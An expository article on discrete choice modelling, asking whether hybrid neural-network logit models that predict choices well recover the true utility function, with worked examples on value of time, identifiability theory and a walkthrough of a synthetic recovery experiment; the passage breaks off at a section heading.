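# Whether a neural network that predicts choices well has recovered the true utility function

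## Choice models, utility functions and the networks added to them

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a short list, such as train or car for the trip to work, a brand of coffee, or an occupation. For each person, the model assigns each option a number, called its utility, and converts these numbers into the probability that the person chooses each option. Economists and transport planners have fitted such models to survey data since the early 1970s. For most of that time, analysts wrote the utility formula by hand. More recently, researchers have used a neural network for part of the formula. A neural network is a flexible function whose many weights a computer adjusts to fit the data. These hybrid choice models often predict choices better than a hand-written formula alone.

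If a hybrid model predicts choices better, researchers may also claim that it has learned what people value and how much. They cannot test that claim directly with survey data, because nobody has ever recorded a commuter's true utility. Instead, they choose a utility function, simulate commuters' choices from it, fit the hybrid model to those choices, and compare the estimated utility function with the one they chose.

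### One commuter, two options

Take a commuter who can get to work by car or by train. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a chapter of an online course in travel modelling, describes utility as an indicator of value to an individual, and the commuter takes whichever option has more of it. The analyst sees only some of what goes into that value: travel times, fares, perhaps the commuter's income. Random utility theory therefore splits the utility of option $i$ for person $n$ in two:

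$$U_{in} = V_{in} + \varepsilon_{in}$$

Here $V$ is the systematic utility, a function of the option's attributes and the person's traits, and $\varepsilon$ is a random term for everything else. *Binary Choice*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory at EPFL, puts mood and experience in the random term, along with measurement and specification errors. The term is random because the analyst can't observe everything that affects the choice, even though the commuter may know exactly why they drove on Tuesday.

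*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described a person as randomly drawing a new scale of values at each choice and then picking the best option on that scale. McFadden points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population in which utilities differ between people but stay fixed for each person, and economists prefer this second interpretation.

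To get probabilities, the analyst has to assume something about $\varepsilon$. If the random terms are independent draws from one extreme-value distribution, which looks much like a normal curve with a longer right tail, the result is the multinomial logit (MNL):

$$P_n(i) = \frac{\exp(V_{in})}{\sum_j \exp(V_{jn})}$$

TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the next chapter of the same course, gives an example in which each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.045 and each cent of cost lowers it by 0.004. The car takes 25 minutes and costs 1.75 dollars. The train ("transit" in the course) takes 55 minutes and costs 1.25 dollars. The train's utility also includes a constant of −0.650, which represents the average effect of whatever the formula leaves out, relative to the car.

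$$V_{car} = -0.045 \times 25 - 0.004 \times 175 = -1.825$$

$$V_{train} = -0.650 - 0.045 \times 55 - 0.004 \times 125 = -3.625$$

The exponentials are 0.161 and 0.027. With only these two options, the car's probability is 0.161 divided by 0.188, or 0.86, and the train's is 0.14. If the train were ten minutes faster, its utility would rise to −3.175 and its probability to 0.21, so about 21 out of a hundred such commuters would take it, up from about 14.

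A well-known limitation of the logit formula is that adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. The odds of car against train here are about six to one, and they would stay at six to one even if the new option were a second train line identical to the first. More plausibly, the two lines would split the existing train passengers. Other assumptions about the random term avoid this problem but make the computation harder.

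### What planners want the coefficients for

The coefficients −0.045 and −0.004 mean little on their own, since utility has no natural unit. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio that does have a unit, 11.25 cents a minute, or 6.75 dollars an hour. This is the value of time, the money this commuter would give up to save an hour of travel. Small and Verhoef (2007), in *Travel Demand*, count such ratios among the most economically meaningful results a choice model can give.

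Coefficients also determine elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a choice probability $P$ when an attribute changes by one percent. In a logit model with linear utility, it equals $\beta x (1 - P)$, where $x$ is the attribute and $\beta$ its coefficient. For the train fare it is −0.004 × 125 × 0.86, or about −0.43, so a ten percent fare rise would cut this commuter's probability of taking the train by roughly four percent. Small and Verhoef give −0.4 as a rule of thumb for real transit systems, so the figure is in a believable range, though the close match is luck because the coefficients come from a teaching example.

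Nothing forces a coefficient to be the same for everybody. In one of Small and Verhoef's examples the analyst divides travel cost by the traveller's wage $w$ and adds a term for the square of travel time $T$:

$$V = \beta_1 \frac{c}{w} + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 T^2 \qquad \text{value of time} = \frac{\beta_2 + 2\beta_3 T}{\beta_1}\, w$$

The effective cost coefficient is now $\beta_1 / w$, so a dollar matters less to a high earner, and the value of time depends on the wage and the trip's duration. A taste function is a rule for how a coefficient varies with a person's traits. Much of the work on hybrid models is an attempt to learn these functions from data instead of guessing them.

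A ridership forecast helps a planner size a transit line, but setting fares requires knowing how riders respond to price, and deciding whether to build the line requires measuring its benefits, usually with a value of time. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), the British government's guidance for transport appraisal, instructs analysts to multiply forecast time savings by official values of time, then repeat the calculation with those values raised and lowered by 25 percent for commuting and 60 percent for other non-work trips. The official values come from research published in 2015, in which people chose between hypothetical journeys. Values can differ by similar amounts between agencies. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists 16.45 dollars an hour for a transit passenger in its own benefit-cost model and 21.80 dollars for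 local personal travel in federal guidance. The same time savings are therefore worth about a third more under the federal figure.

A model can also forecast well with wrong coefficients. Daniel McFadden, who derived the logit model from random utility, described his best-known forecast in Access Magazine. Before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden wrote that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and bus use once BART was running. A planner who used the model to decide how much parking the stations needed would have built too little.

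A sound policy forecast requires more than recovering the utility function, even with the correct coefficients. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* that planners ask what would happen if they changed something, and that one change may cause others. For example, a rise in income may lead a household to buy a car, and a model that raises income while holding car ownership fixed will miss that part of the response.

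### Fitting the model, and scoring it

The coefficients above were given, but in practice the analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. TFResource gives an example with three travellers and a single coefficient $\beta$ on travel time. The first faces 30 minutes by car or 50 by bus, and drives. The second could save ten minutes by taking the bus but drives anyway. The third could also save ten minutes by taking the bus, and does.

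When $\beta$ is zero, the model gives each mode a probability of 0.5, so the three choices together have a probability of 0.125. As $\beta$ becomes more negative, the model gives a higher probability to the choices of the two travellers who took the faster mode and a lower probability to the choice of the one who did not. The product of the three probabilities peaks at 0.178, when $\beta = -0.076$, and falls to 0.103 at $\beta = -0.2$.

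Software works with the logarithm of this product. Averaging it over the choices and flipping its sign gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a standard score for how well a model predicts; lower is better. For the three travellers, the NLL is 0.693 at $\beta = 0$, 0.575 at the best value and 0.757 at $\beta = -0.2$. The other common score is prediction accuracy, the share of choices in which the person took the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Accuracy here is two out of three for every negative $\beta$, because only the sign of $\beta$ determines which mode has the higher predicted probability. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a mild dislike of travel time from one a hundred times as strong.

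### From one layer to many

A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and most layers then apply a nonlinear function to those sums. Stacking such layers lets a network approximate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, given enough data.

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, show that the MNL is a very simple network of this kind. A single linear layer multiplies each option's time and cost by two weights, which are the same for every option, and adds the results. The weights are the coefficients and the sums are the systematic utilities. A softmax, the usual last step in a classification network, then exponentiates each sum and divides by the total of the exponentials, which is the logit formula. Minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss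 for such networks, is the same as maximising the likelihood. Small and Verhoef note that with linear utility the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so a routine that keeps increasing it reaches the best coefficients. This is no longer guaranteed when the network has hidden layers.

Researchers add layers because the hand-written formula is a guess, and a wrong guess distorts the estimated coefficients as well as the forecast. Suppose the discomfort of travel grows with the square of travel time, but the analyst fits a straight line. The model then has the same value of time for a ten-minute trip and a ninety-minute trip, and it may be wrong for both. Or suppose high earners tend to prefer the car for reasons other than travel time, and also tend to live near the fast train lines. If the formula omits income, the time coefficient will absorb some of income's effect.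 Sifringer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found severe bias of this sort in coefficients and in the quantities computed from them.

Replacing the whole formula with a network removes the need to guess its form. But Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Discrete Choice Model*, observe that many networks can fit the same data equally well, and not all of them describe behaviour realistically. They cite earlier work in which individual training runs produced values of time that were negative, zero or infinite.

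Hybrid models are a compromise between the two. In the general form that Sifringer and colleagues give, systematic utility is a written part plus a learned part:

$$V_{in} = f_i(\mathcal{X}_n; \beta) + r_i(\mathcal{Q}_n; w)$$

The analyst specifies $f$, whose coefficients $\beta$ have a meaning, such as the weight on cost. The network supplies $r$, whose weights $w$ nobody tries to interpret. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ are the variables that go into $f$ and $r$ respectively, and one fitting procedure estimates $\beta$ and $w$ together. Sifringer and colleagues' own model, L-MNL, adds the network's output directly to utility. In the TasteNet-MNL of Han and colleagues, the network turns a person's traits into coefficients, which then multiply attributes such as travel time. In both models, the hope is that the network will capture whatever the analyst did not know how to specify, so that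 these omissions do not distort the coefficients the analyst did specify.

### What there is to recover

In the least demanding sense, a model has "recovered the truth" if it gives the right choice probabilities. McFadden calls these observable in the sense that, if people face the same choice repeatedly, the share who pick each option approaches its probability. Utilities have no such counterpart in the data. Adding the same amount to the utilities of car and train leaves both probabilities unchanged, so modellers have to fix a zero point, as well as a unit, before they compare utilities.

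Recovering the utility function or the taste functions is a stronger result, because it requires learning the whole curve that links travel time to utility, or income to the cost coefficient. A model can have the right probabilities for every commuter in the sample and still get the curve wrong elsewhere. If every train trip in the data takes between 50 and 60 minutes, the learned curve may be accurate in that range but badly wrong at 20 minutes, where a planner considering a faster line would need it.

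Individual coefficients can be wrong even when the utility function is right. Suppose the true effect of a minute on the train is −0.045, and that a hybrid model's written part has a coefficient of −0.030 while its network, which also takes travel time as an input, contributes the other −0.015. The total is correct, but an analyst who divides the written time coefficient by the cost coefficient will report a value of time of 4.50 dollars an hour instead of the true 6.75.

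Whether any of these can be recovered correctly depends partly on the data. Suppose every commuter in a survey finds the train exactly 50 cents cheaper than the car. A cost coefficient of −0.004 with a train constant of −0.650 then gives the same probabilities as a cost coefficient of zero with a constant of −0.450. The first pair implies a value of time of 6.75 dollars an hour and the second an infinite one, and adding a million more commuters with the same 50-cent gap would not help to choose between them. The cost coefficient is not identifiable from these data, even though commuters still care about money. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, another set of slides from the Lausanne group, makes the same point about a different parameter, which is that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

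Identifiability depends on the model and the design of the data, but recovery also depends on the sample, so a fit can fail to recover a parameter that is identifiable. Small and Verhoef describe a model of car ownership with an indicator for high income, fitted to a sample in which every high-income household happens to own a car. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficient on that indicator grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The true coefficient is finite because some high-income households have no car (1.5 percent of the highest-income households in the United States in 2001), and a larger sample would include some of them.

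## What choice data can determine about utility

Even an unlimited sample of choices cannot determine some features of utility. Suppose an analyst knows the exact probability that each kind of commuter takes the train at every combination of time and fare that occurs. A better network or longer training could not add to that knowledge, so no model can recover from choice data any feature of utility that these probabilities don't determine.

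### A zero point and a unit

A commuter takes the train if $V_{train} + \varepsilon_{train}$ is greater than $V_{car} + \varepsilon_{car}$. Adding a constant $c$ to both utilities changes both sides equally, so the choice stays the same. In the logit formula the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(V_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(V_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(V_i)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(V_j)} = P(i)$$

The constant can differ between commuters and can be any function of income, age or the day's weather, as long as the same amount is added to every option's utility. If a higher income made both car and train more pleasant by the same amount, choices between them would not show it. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, describes an automatic warning for variables that take the same value for all options. In her lecture slides *Nonparametric Identification* (2021), the economist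 Rosa Matzkin sets the utility of one option to zero, so that every other utility is a difference from it.

When a network has one output per option, two training runs can produce outputs that look unrelated but differ only by a function of the commuter's traits that is the same for every option. A fair comparison with the true utility function therefore uses differences between options, because the shared function cancels.

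The unit is just as arbitrary. If $k$ is positive, $kV_{train} + k\varepsilon_{train}$ exceeds $kV_{car} + k\varepsilon_{car}$ in exactly the cases where the original inequality holds. Let the random term be $s$ times a standard extreme-value draw, so that $s$ measures how noisy choices are. The logit formula becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(V_i / s)}{\sum_j \exp(V_j / s)}$$

and only the ratio $V/s$ affects the probabilities. The commuter's coefficients of −0.045 per minute and −0.004 per cent, with $s = 1$, give the same probabilities as −0.090 and −0.008 with $s = 2$. Analysts usually set $s = 1$, which makes the variance of the random term $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

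An estimated coefficient is therefore a taste divided by an unknown amount of noise, $s$. If commuters in a second city have the same tastes but choose twice as noisily, their estimated coefficients will be half as large. Their value of time will be the same, because $s$ cancels when one coefficient is divided by the other.

This model adds a random term of known shape to a systematic utility, so choice data leave only the zero point and unit of utility undetermined. Without that structure, they leave much more undetermined. Applying any increasing function to all of one person's utilities, with the noise included, preserves that person's ranking of the options and therefore their choice. *Integrability and Identification in Multinomial Choice Models* (2019) gives an example in which the utility of one option becomes an observed quantity, such as the money left after paying for it, and all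 the randomness moves into the other options without changing the choice probabilities.

### From probabilities back to utilities

With the logit formula and $s = 1$, the analyst can run the calculation backwards. The probabilities of options 1 and 0 have the same denominator, so it disappears when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{P_1}{P_0} = \frac{\exp(V_1)}{\exp(V_0)} = \exp(V_1 - V_0) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{P_1}{P_0} = V_1 - V_0$$

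The left-hand side is the log-odds. For the commuter with a 0.142 probability of taking the train, it is ln(0.142/0.858), or −1.80, which is the difference between the two utilities in the worked example. If the train becomes ten minutes faster, the probability rises to 0.206 and the log-odds to −1.35. If instead the fare falls by 50 cents, the probability rises to 0.168 and the log-odds to −1.60. Ten minutes are worth 0.45 units of utility and 50 cents are worth 0.20, or 0.045 a minute and 0.004 a cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a value of time of 11.25 cents a minute, or 6.75 dollars an hour. Given that utility is linear in time and cost, these three probabilities are enough to determine the value of time.

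The inversion works for any model that ends in the logit formula, even one that is a neural network throughout. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it to interpret such networks. The paper computes utility differences from the predicted probabilities, and the value of time by dividing the change in probability per minute by the change in probability per dollar.

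### When prediction implies recovery

A model has recovered the utility differences if its predicted choice probabilities are exactly right at every attribute value the analyst intends to use, and if the random terms follow the distribution the analyst assumes when converting those probabilities into utility differences.

A small error in probability can mean a large error in utility. Suppose the true probability of taking the train is 1 percent and the model estimates 1.5 percent. The log-odds are off by 0.41, which is equivalent to nine minutes of travel time. At a probability of 50 percent, the same half-percentage-point error is equivalent to less than half a minute. Wang and colleagues score a network's interpretation by the average squared gap between true and estimated probabilities, weighting attribute values by how often they occur in the population. That score counts the two errors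 equally and gives little weight to rare kinds of trip.

Estimated slopes are even less reliable. A learned probability curve could stay within half a percentage point of the true curve but ripple around it, with one full wave every ten minutes of travel time. Near the commuter's train trip, the true curve falls by about 0.0055 a minute, and the ripple would change that slope by up to 0.0031 in either direction. Even with the fare slope exactly right, the estimated value of time would range from about 2.90 to 10.60 dollars an hour. More data shrinks such errors, but it can take a lot. When Wang and colleagues simulated choices from a utility with squared terms, their network needed roughly 100,000 to a million choices to reproduce the true probability curve.

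More data does not help when an attribute does not vary, as with the constant 50-cent fare gap described earlier, or when time and fare vary only together. For example, if both modes charge by the minute, every extra minute on the train might add 2.5 cents of fare. The commuter's log-odds then fall by 0.045 for the minute and 0.010 for the 2.5 cents, or 0.055 in all. Coefficients of −0.030 per minute and −0.010 per cent also produce a fall of 0.055, but they imply a value of time of 1.80 dollars an hour instead of 6.75. Matzkin's exact requirement for a linear function of $K$ variables is that the analyst know its value at $K + 1$ points, arranged so that the resulting equations have a single solution. When the two variables are the time gap and the fare gap, the analyst needs three points that do not lie on one line. A network not restricted to a linear form needs variation throughout the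 region where it will be used.

The distribution of the random terms is the hardest of these conditions to check. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, writes the probability of choosing one of two options as $F[V]$, where $V$ is the difference in systematic utility and $F$ is the distribution function of the difference in random terms. Now let an analyst assume another distribution, $G$. If both functions are continuous and strictly increasing, the utility difference

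$$W = G^{-1}(F(V))$$

gives $G(W) = F(V)$, which is the same probability for every commuter. Each assumed distribution has its own utility curve to match.

Suppose each extra minute of train travel lowers the train's utility by 0.1, and the difference between the random terms follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very fat tails. An analyst who uses the logit formula assumes a logistic distribution instead. The table gives the utility differences that each assumption requires.

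| Extra minutes by train | Probability of train | Utility difference, Cauchy noise | Utility difference, logistic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.250 | −1.0 | −1.10 |
| 20 | 0.148 | −2.0 | −1.75 |
| 40 | 0.078 | −4.0 | −2.47 |
| 60 | 0.053 | −6.0 | −2.89 |

Every minute is actually equally bad. Both models predict these choices perfectly, but the logit analyst estimates that the first ten minutes lower utility by 0.110 each and the last twenty by only 0.021 each. The analyst may then conclude that people on very slow trains hardly mind further delay.

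The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. *discrete choice and glm*, a set of lecture notes, compares the two usual assumptions, the logistic and normal distributions, and finds only very minor differences in the tails when there are two options. A utility difference of −1.8 gives a probability of 0.142 under the logistic distribution and 0.145 under a normal distribution scaled to match it. At −4, the probabilities are 0.018 and 0.009, so which distribution is assumed matters mainly for options that people rarely take.

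Omitted variables can also make the assumed distribution wrong, because their effects go into the random term. In another of their simulations, Wang and colleagues withheld 5 of the 20 variables that determined the choices. The network's probabilities did not converge to the true ones, even with a million observations, although it still captured the general shape of the response to the variables it had.

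The random term may also contain things that the chooser doesn't know. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Hanqi Wang (2026) models people who decide how much costly information to gather about an option before choosing. Applied to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks, the model gives an average probability of taking a task of 2.62 percent with the estimated information costs and 12.87 percent if information were free. The logit formula would convert these averages into utility differences of −3.6 and −1.9, even though the workers' tastes and pay are the same in both cases. Wang also cites a 2020 result by Fosgerau and colleagues that models of costly information can generate the same choice probabilities as standard random utility models. When they do, the probabilities alone can't show which model is right.

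### Identifying utility without assuming its formula

The Cauchy example leaves one important quantity intact. Let the fare enter utility as well, at 0.01 per cent, so that a minute is worth 10 cents. The logit analyst's utility is $W = g(V)$ for some increasing function $g$, and the value of time is a ratio of slopes:

$$\frac{\partial W / \partial T}{\partial W / \partial C} = \frac{g'(V)\,\partial V / \partial T}{g'(V)\,\partial V / \partial C} = \frac{\partial V / \partial T}{\partial V / \partial C}$$

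The distortion $g'$ cancels, so the analyst gets a value of time of 10 cents a minute everywhere despite assuming the wrong noise. This requires a utility function that can be nonlinear in time and cost jointly. If the analyst lets utility curve in time but assumes it is linear in cost, only the time term can capture the distortion, and the estimated value of time may fall as the train gets slower.

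A theorem in Matzkin's slides applies when outcomes depend only on a single index of the attributes, such as the utility difference, and on noise that is independent of the attributes. If neither the noise distribution nor the form of the index is known, two index functions fit the data equally well exactly when one is a continuous, strictly increasing transformation of the other. Choice data can then determine the ranking of combinations of time and fare, including ties, but not how much better one combination is than another.

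To go further, the analyst has to restrict the shape of utility. Matzkin mentions homogeneity of degree one, which means that doubling every attribute doubles the utility, together with a known value at one point. Another restriction is a sum in which one attribute has a known coefficient. Let utility be $-C + h(T)$, and fix the value of $h$ at one travel time $T_0$. If a second function $-C + \tilde h(T)$ fits equally well, then $-C + h(T) = g(-C + \tilde h(T))$ for some increasing $g$. The two functions agree at $T_0$ for every value of $C$, so $g$ returns its input unchanged, and $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the same.

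Matzkin reached these results in stages. *Semiparametric Estimation of Monotone and Concave Utility Functions for Polychotomous Choice Models* (Matzkin, 1991) allows utility to have any form with properties such as monotonicity and concavity, but requires the noise distribution to be known except for a few parameters. *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation* (Matzkin, 1992) also drops the parametric form of the noise, for choices between two options. *Nonparametric identification and estimation of polychotomous choice models* (Matzkin, 1993) extends this to more than two options, where the utility function is identifiable and the noise distribution sometimes is.

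Choice data with enough variation in fares can reveal the value of travel time without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Suppose the train's advantage in cents is minus the fare gap plus an unknown function $m$ of the time gap plus noise. With the time gap fixed, as the fare gap moves from hugely in the train's favour to hugely against it, the share of commuters on the train falls from one to zero, and the shape of that curve reveals the noise distribution. If making the train ten minutes faster shifts the whole curve by 112.5 cents, the ten minutes are worth 112.5 cents.

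An attribute that has the same role as the fare here is called a special regressor, after work Arthur Lewbel published in 2000. In the version Matzkin presents, it must be able to take any real value, whatever the values of the other attributes. Lewbel showed that the noise may depend on the other attributes, as long as it is independent of the special regressor when those attributes are held fixed.

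Surveys don't include train fares as low as minus forty dollars. With a narrower range of fares, and noise that is independent of all the attributes, the analyst can still measure the sideways shift between the two curves wherever they reach the same probability, but the tails of the noise distribution remain unknown. Later work tries to replace the wide range of fares with other assumptions. *Integrability and Identification in Multinomial Choice Models* relies on smooth choice probabilities and the fact that people choose within a budget. Hanqi Wang uses probability functions so smooth that their values on an interval determine them everywhere else. This is a valid way to prove identification but weak support for extrapolating from a sample, because two such functions can be nearly equal on the interval and far apart outside it.

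Many practical questions can be answered without the full utility model. Berry and Haile, in *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice*, distinguish that model from demand, the rule that links the characteristics of the options to the choice probabilities. Demand can be identified under weaker conditions than the full model. For example, a ridership forecast for a fare within the range already observed needs only the choice probabilities.

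### Network weights and the function they compute

Neural networks add another kind of ambiguity, which turns out to be harmless. A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units computes

$$r(z) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h \max(0,\; w_h \cdot z + b_h)$$

where $z$ holds the inputs, such as a commuter's traits, and $a_h$, $w_h$ and $b_h$ are the weights of hidden unit $h$. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, only reorders the sum. Multiplying $w_h$ and $b_h$ by 2 and halving $a_h$ also leaves the output unchanged, because the function $\max(0, x)$ doubles when its input doubles. The best network that Han and colleagues found for one of their synthetic data sets has 60 hidden units. They can be ordered in about $8 \times 10^{81}$ ways, and every ordering allows endless rescalings. A penalty on large weights, which the team used, favours some scalings over others but does nothing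 about the orderings.

Wang and colleagues therefore call interpreting individual weights vacuous and interpret the estimated function instead. Han and colleagues likewise expect the weights to differ greatly between training runs while the tastes the network computes stay relatively stable. They trained their model 100 times from different random starting weights. On the data set just mentioned, the average error in the value of time was 20 cents an hour, with a standard deviation across runs of 6 cents.

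The logit inversion shows why a taste function can be identifiable when the weights behind it are not. Among commuters with the same traits $z$, the log-odds of train against car are

$$\ln\frac{P_{train}}{P_{car}} = \alpha(z) + \beta_T(z)\,\Delta T + \beta_C(z)\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta T$ and $\Delta C$ are the gaps in time and cost, and $\alpha(z)$ is the constant for that group. This is a linear equation with three unknowns. Three probabilities, at three pairs of gaps that do not lie on one line, determine them, and the analyst can repeat the calculation for every value of $z$. The network's architecture plays no part in the argument.

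The argument requires enough variation within each group. If all high earners live near the same fast line and face the same time gap, the choice probabilities do not determine their time coefficient, no matter how much the rest of the sample varies. Any estimate the network gives for them is extrapolated from people with other incomes.

### Fixing the cost coefficient at −1

Analysts who want a value of time often set the cost coefficient to −1, with cost in dollars, so that the time coefficient with its sign reversed is the value of time in dollars per minute. Matzkin likewise gives one attribute a known coefficient. This is a legitimate choice of unit in that setting because the noise distribution is free and its spread can adjust to fit the data. A standard logit already sets the unit by fixing the spread at $s = 1$. Fixing the cost coefficient as well adds an assumption about behaviour,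 that one extra dollar always changes the log-odds by exactly one.

Fixing both the fare coefficient and the scale of the error term is more than a harmless convention, because the model's predictions then depend on whether the data list fares in dollars or cents. If both are fixed at one, a one-dollar change in fare shifts the log-odds by one when fares are in dollars, but a one-cent change has the same effect when they are in cents.

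For the commuter in the worked example, a dollar changes the log-odds by 0.40. Suppose an analyst fixes the cost coefficient at −1 and the noise scale at 1, and the fare gap is the same for everyone in the data. The log-odds fall by 0.045 with each extra minute by train, so the estimated value of time is 4.5 cents a minute, or 2.70 dollars an hour. The true value is 6.75 dollars an hour, and the error comes entirely from fixing both parameters. If fares varied, the model would predict too strong a response to them, and a version with a free scale would fit better.

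The remedy is to estimate one more parameter. With utility written as

$$V = \lambda\,(-C - \omega(z)\,T)$$

the function $\omega(z)$ is the value of time for a person with traits $z$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a dollar weighs against the noise. Leaving the cost coefficient free and dividing by it afterwards is equivalent. Even a single $\lambda$ for everyone is an assumption, and it fails if high earners respond less to a dollar, as they do when the analyst divides cost by the wage.

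In Han and colleagues' synthetic data, the restriction holds by construction. They gave cost a coefficient of −1 for both options and drew the noise from an extreme-value distribution. The logit models they compared with their network also fix this coefficient at −1, so every model started with the correct scale. The comparison is fair, but it does not test whether any of the models could have estimated the scale along with the tastes. That test would require data with a true cost coefficient other than −1 and models that estimate the coefficient themselves.

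## A recovery test step by step

In a 2022 experiment published in *Transportation Research Part B*, Han and colleagues fixed the cost coefficient and the noise at their true values, so their network only had to learn how the values of travel time and waiting time depend on a person's traits. They report the true function, the estimates and many of the steps in between, so a reader can see where the errors come from. Researchers still rely on this kind of test. *Functional effects models* (2025) calls a synthetic experiment "the only true way" to assess how well such models describe behaviour, and for the same reason Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, simulated decisions about humanitarian aid with a known answer.

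### A network inside a logit model

The model, TasteNet-MNL, has two parts. TasteNet is a small neural network with three inputs: a person's income, whether they work full time, and whether their schedule is flexible. Its two outputs are a coefficient for travel time and a coefficient for waiting time. The other part is an ordinary logit model of a choice between two options, in which these coefficients multiply the minutes that each option takes:

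$$V_{in} = ASC_i - cost_{in} + \beta_T(z_n)\, time_{in} + \beta_W(z_n)\, wait_{in}$$

Here $z_n$ holds the three traits of person $n$, and $ASC_i$ is a constant for option $i$, like the train constant in the commuter example. The network does not take the options' times and costs as inputs. One procedure fits both parts together. The network is never given the correct coefficients, so it learns about tastes only from the choices. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) uses a similar design in economics, passing the hidden layers through a "parameter layer" whose outputs are the coefficients of an economic model.

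Before a coefficient reaches the logit formula, it passes through a function $T$ that keeps it from being positive. Han and colleagues tried two such functions:

$$T(x) = \min(0, x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad T(x) = -e^{-x}$$

The first function leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. The second is negative for every input. With either function, the network cannot give anyone a negative value of time, even people with traits that never occur in the data. A penalty for wrong signs during training would not guarantee this, because it acts only on the people in the training sample.

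The team thus built three assumptions into the model. Utility is linear in cost, time and waiting, tastes depend only on the three listed traits, and nobody enjoys delay. These assumptions are all true in the simulated world, and the experiment tests only what the network can add to them.

### The planted utility function

The true coefficients are

$$\beta_T = -0.1 - 0.5\,inc - 0.1\,full + 0.05\,flex - 0.2\,inc \cdot full + 0.05\,inc \cdot flex + 0.1\,full \cdot flex$$

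$$\beta_W = -0.2 - 0.8\,inc - 0.3\,full + 0.1\,flex - 0.3\,inc \cdot full + 0.08\,inc \cdot flex + 0.3\,full \cdot flex$$

Income, $inc$, is in dollars per minute. The variable $full$ is one for people who work full time, $flex$ is one for people with a flexible schedule, and both are zero otherwise. The products are interactions. For instance, the term $-0.2\,inc \cdot full$ makes the value of time rise faster with income among full-time workers. Because the cost coefficient is −1, the value of time in dollars per minute is $-\beta_T$. A full-time worker with a fixed schedule who earns 30 dollars an hour, or 0.5 dollars a minute, has a value of time of 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55 dollars a minute, or 33 dollars an hour.

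Since $full$ and $flex$ take only two values each, the formula amounts to one straight line in income for each of four groups.

| Group | Median income per hour | Value of time, dollars per minute | Value of time per hour at median income | Value of waiting time per hour at median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not full time, fixed schedule | $15 | 0.10 + 0.50 inc | $13.50 | $24.00 |
| Not full time, flexible | $15 | 0.05 + 0.45 inc | $9.75 | $16.80 |
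| Full time, fixed schedule | $30 | 0.20 + 0.70 inc | $33.00 | $63.00 |
| Full time, flexible | $30 | 0.05 + 0.65 inc | $22.50 | $36.60 |

The network therefore has eight straight lines to learn, four for each taste. Han and colleagues describe interactions as one convenient form of nonlinearity and expect the network to learn others. They may well be right, but straight lines suit their network unusually well. The settings their search selected use $\max(0, x)$ in the hidden units and $\min(0, x)$ at the output, so every function the network can produce consists of straight pieces. This test doesn't show how accurately the network would recover a smooth curve from the same number of choices.

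### Simulating the choices

Each simulated person has a 50% chance of working full-time and, independently, a 50% chance of having a flexible schedule. Income is drawn from a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a median of 30 dollars an hour for full-time workers and 15 for the others. Each option gets a travel time between 5 and 100 minutes, a waiting time between 5 and 30 minutes and a cost between 20 cents and 100 dollars. From these values, the true utility function gives the probability of choosing each of the two options, and the computer draws the choice from those probabilities.

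Suppose a full-time, flexible worker earning 30 dollars an hour chooses between two options. The first costs 40 dollars, with 60 minutes of travel and 10 of waiting. The second costs 50 dollars, with 40 minutes of travel and 5 of waiting, and its true constant is −0.1.

$$V_0 = -40 - 0.375 \times 60 - 0.61 \times 10 = -68.60$$

$$V_1 = -0.1 - 50 - 0.375 \times 40 - 0.61 \times 5 = -68.15$$

The simulated worker chooses the second option with probability 0.61 and the first with probability 0.39. The data used to fit the models include only the option chosen, not these probabilities.

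If the options were drawn independently from such wide ranges, most choices would be nearly certain. For this worker, a 40-minute difference in travel time is worth 15 units of utility, so with nothing to offset it, the slower option would have a probability below one in a million. Yet the most probable option under the true utility function matches only 78.8 percent of the test choices. In most of the simulated choices, then, the cost difference presumably comes close to offsetting the differences in time and waiting, although Han and colleagues give only the range of costs and do not describe any such pairing. Close choices between a faster option and a cheaper one are the most informative for estimating a value of time, so 10,000 of them may be more informative than 10,000 answers from an ordinary survey.

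The team simulated 14,000 choices and split them at random. It used 10,000 to fit the models and 2,000, the development set, to choose among versions of the network. It held out the other 2,000 as the test set. In the 14,000 choices, travel time and waiting time are independent. The team also made a second data set in which their correlation is 0.6.

### Rivals and settings

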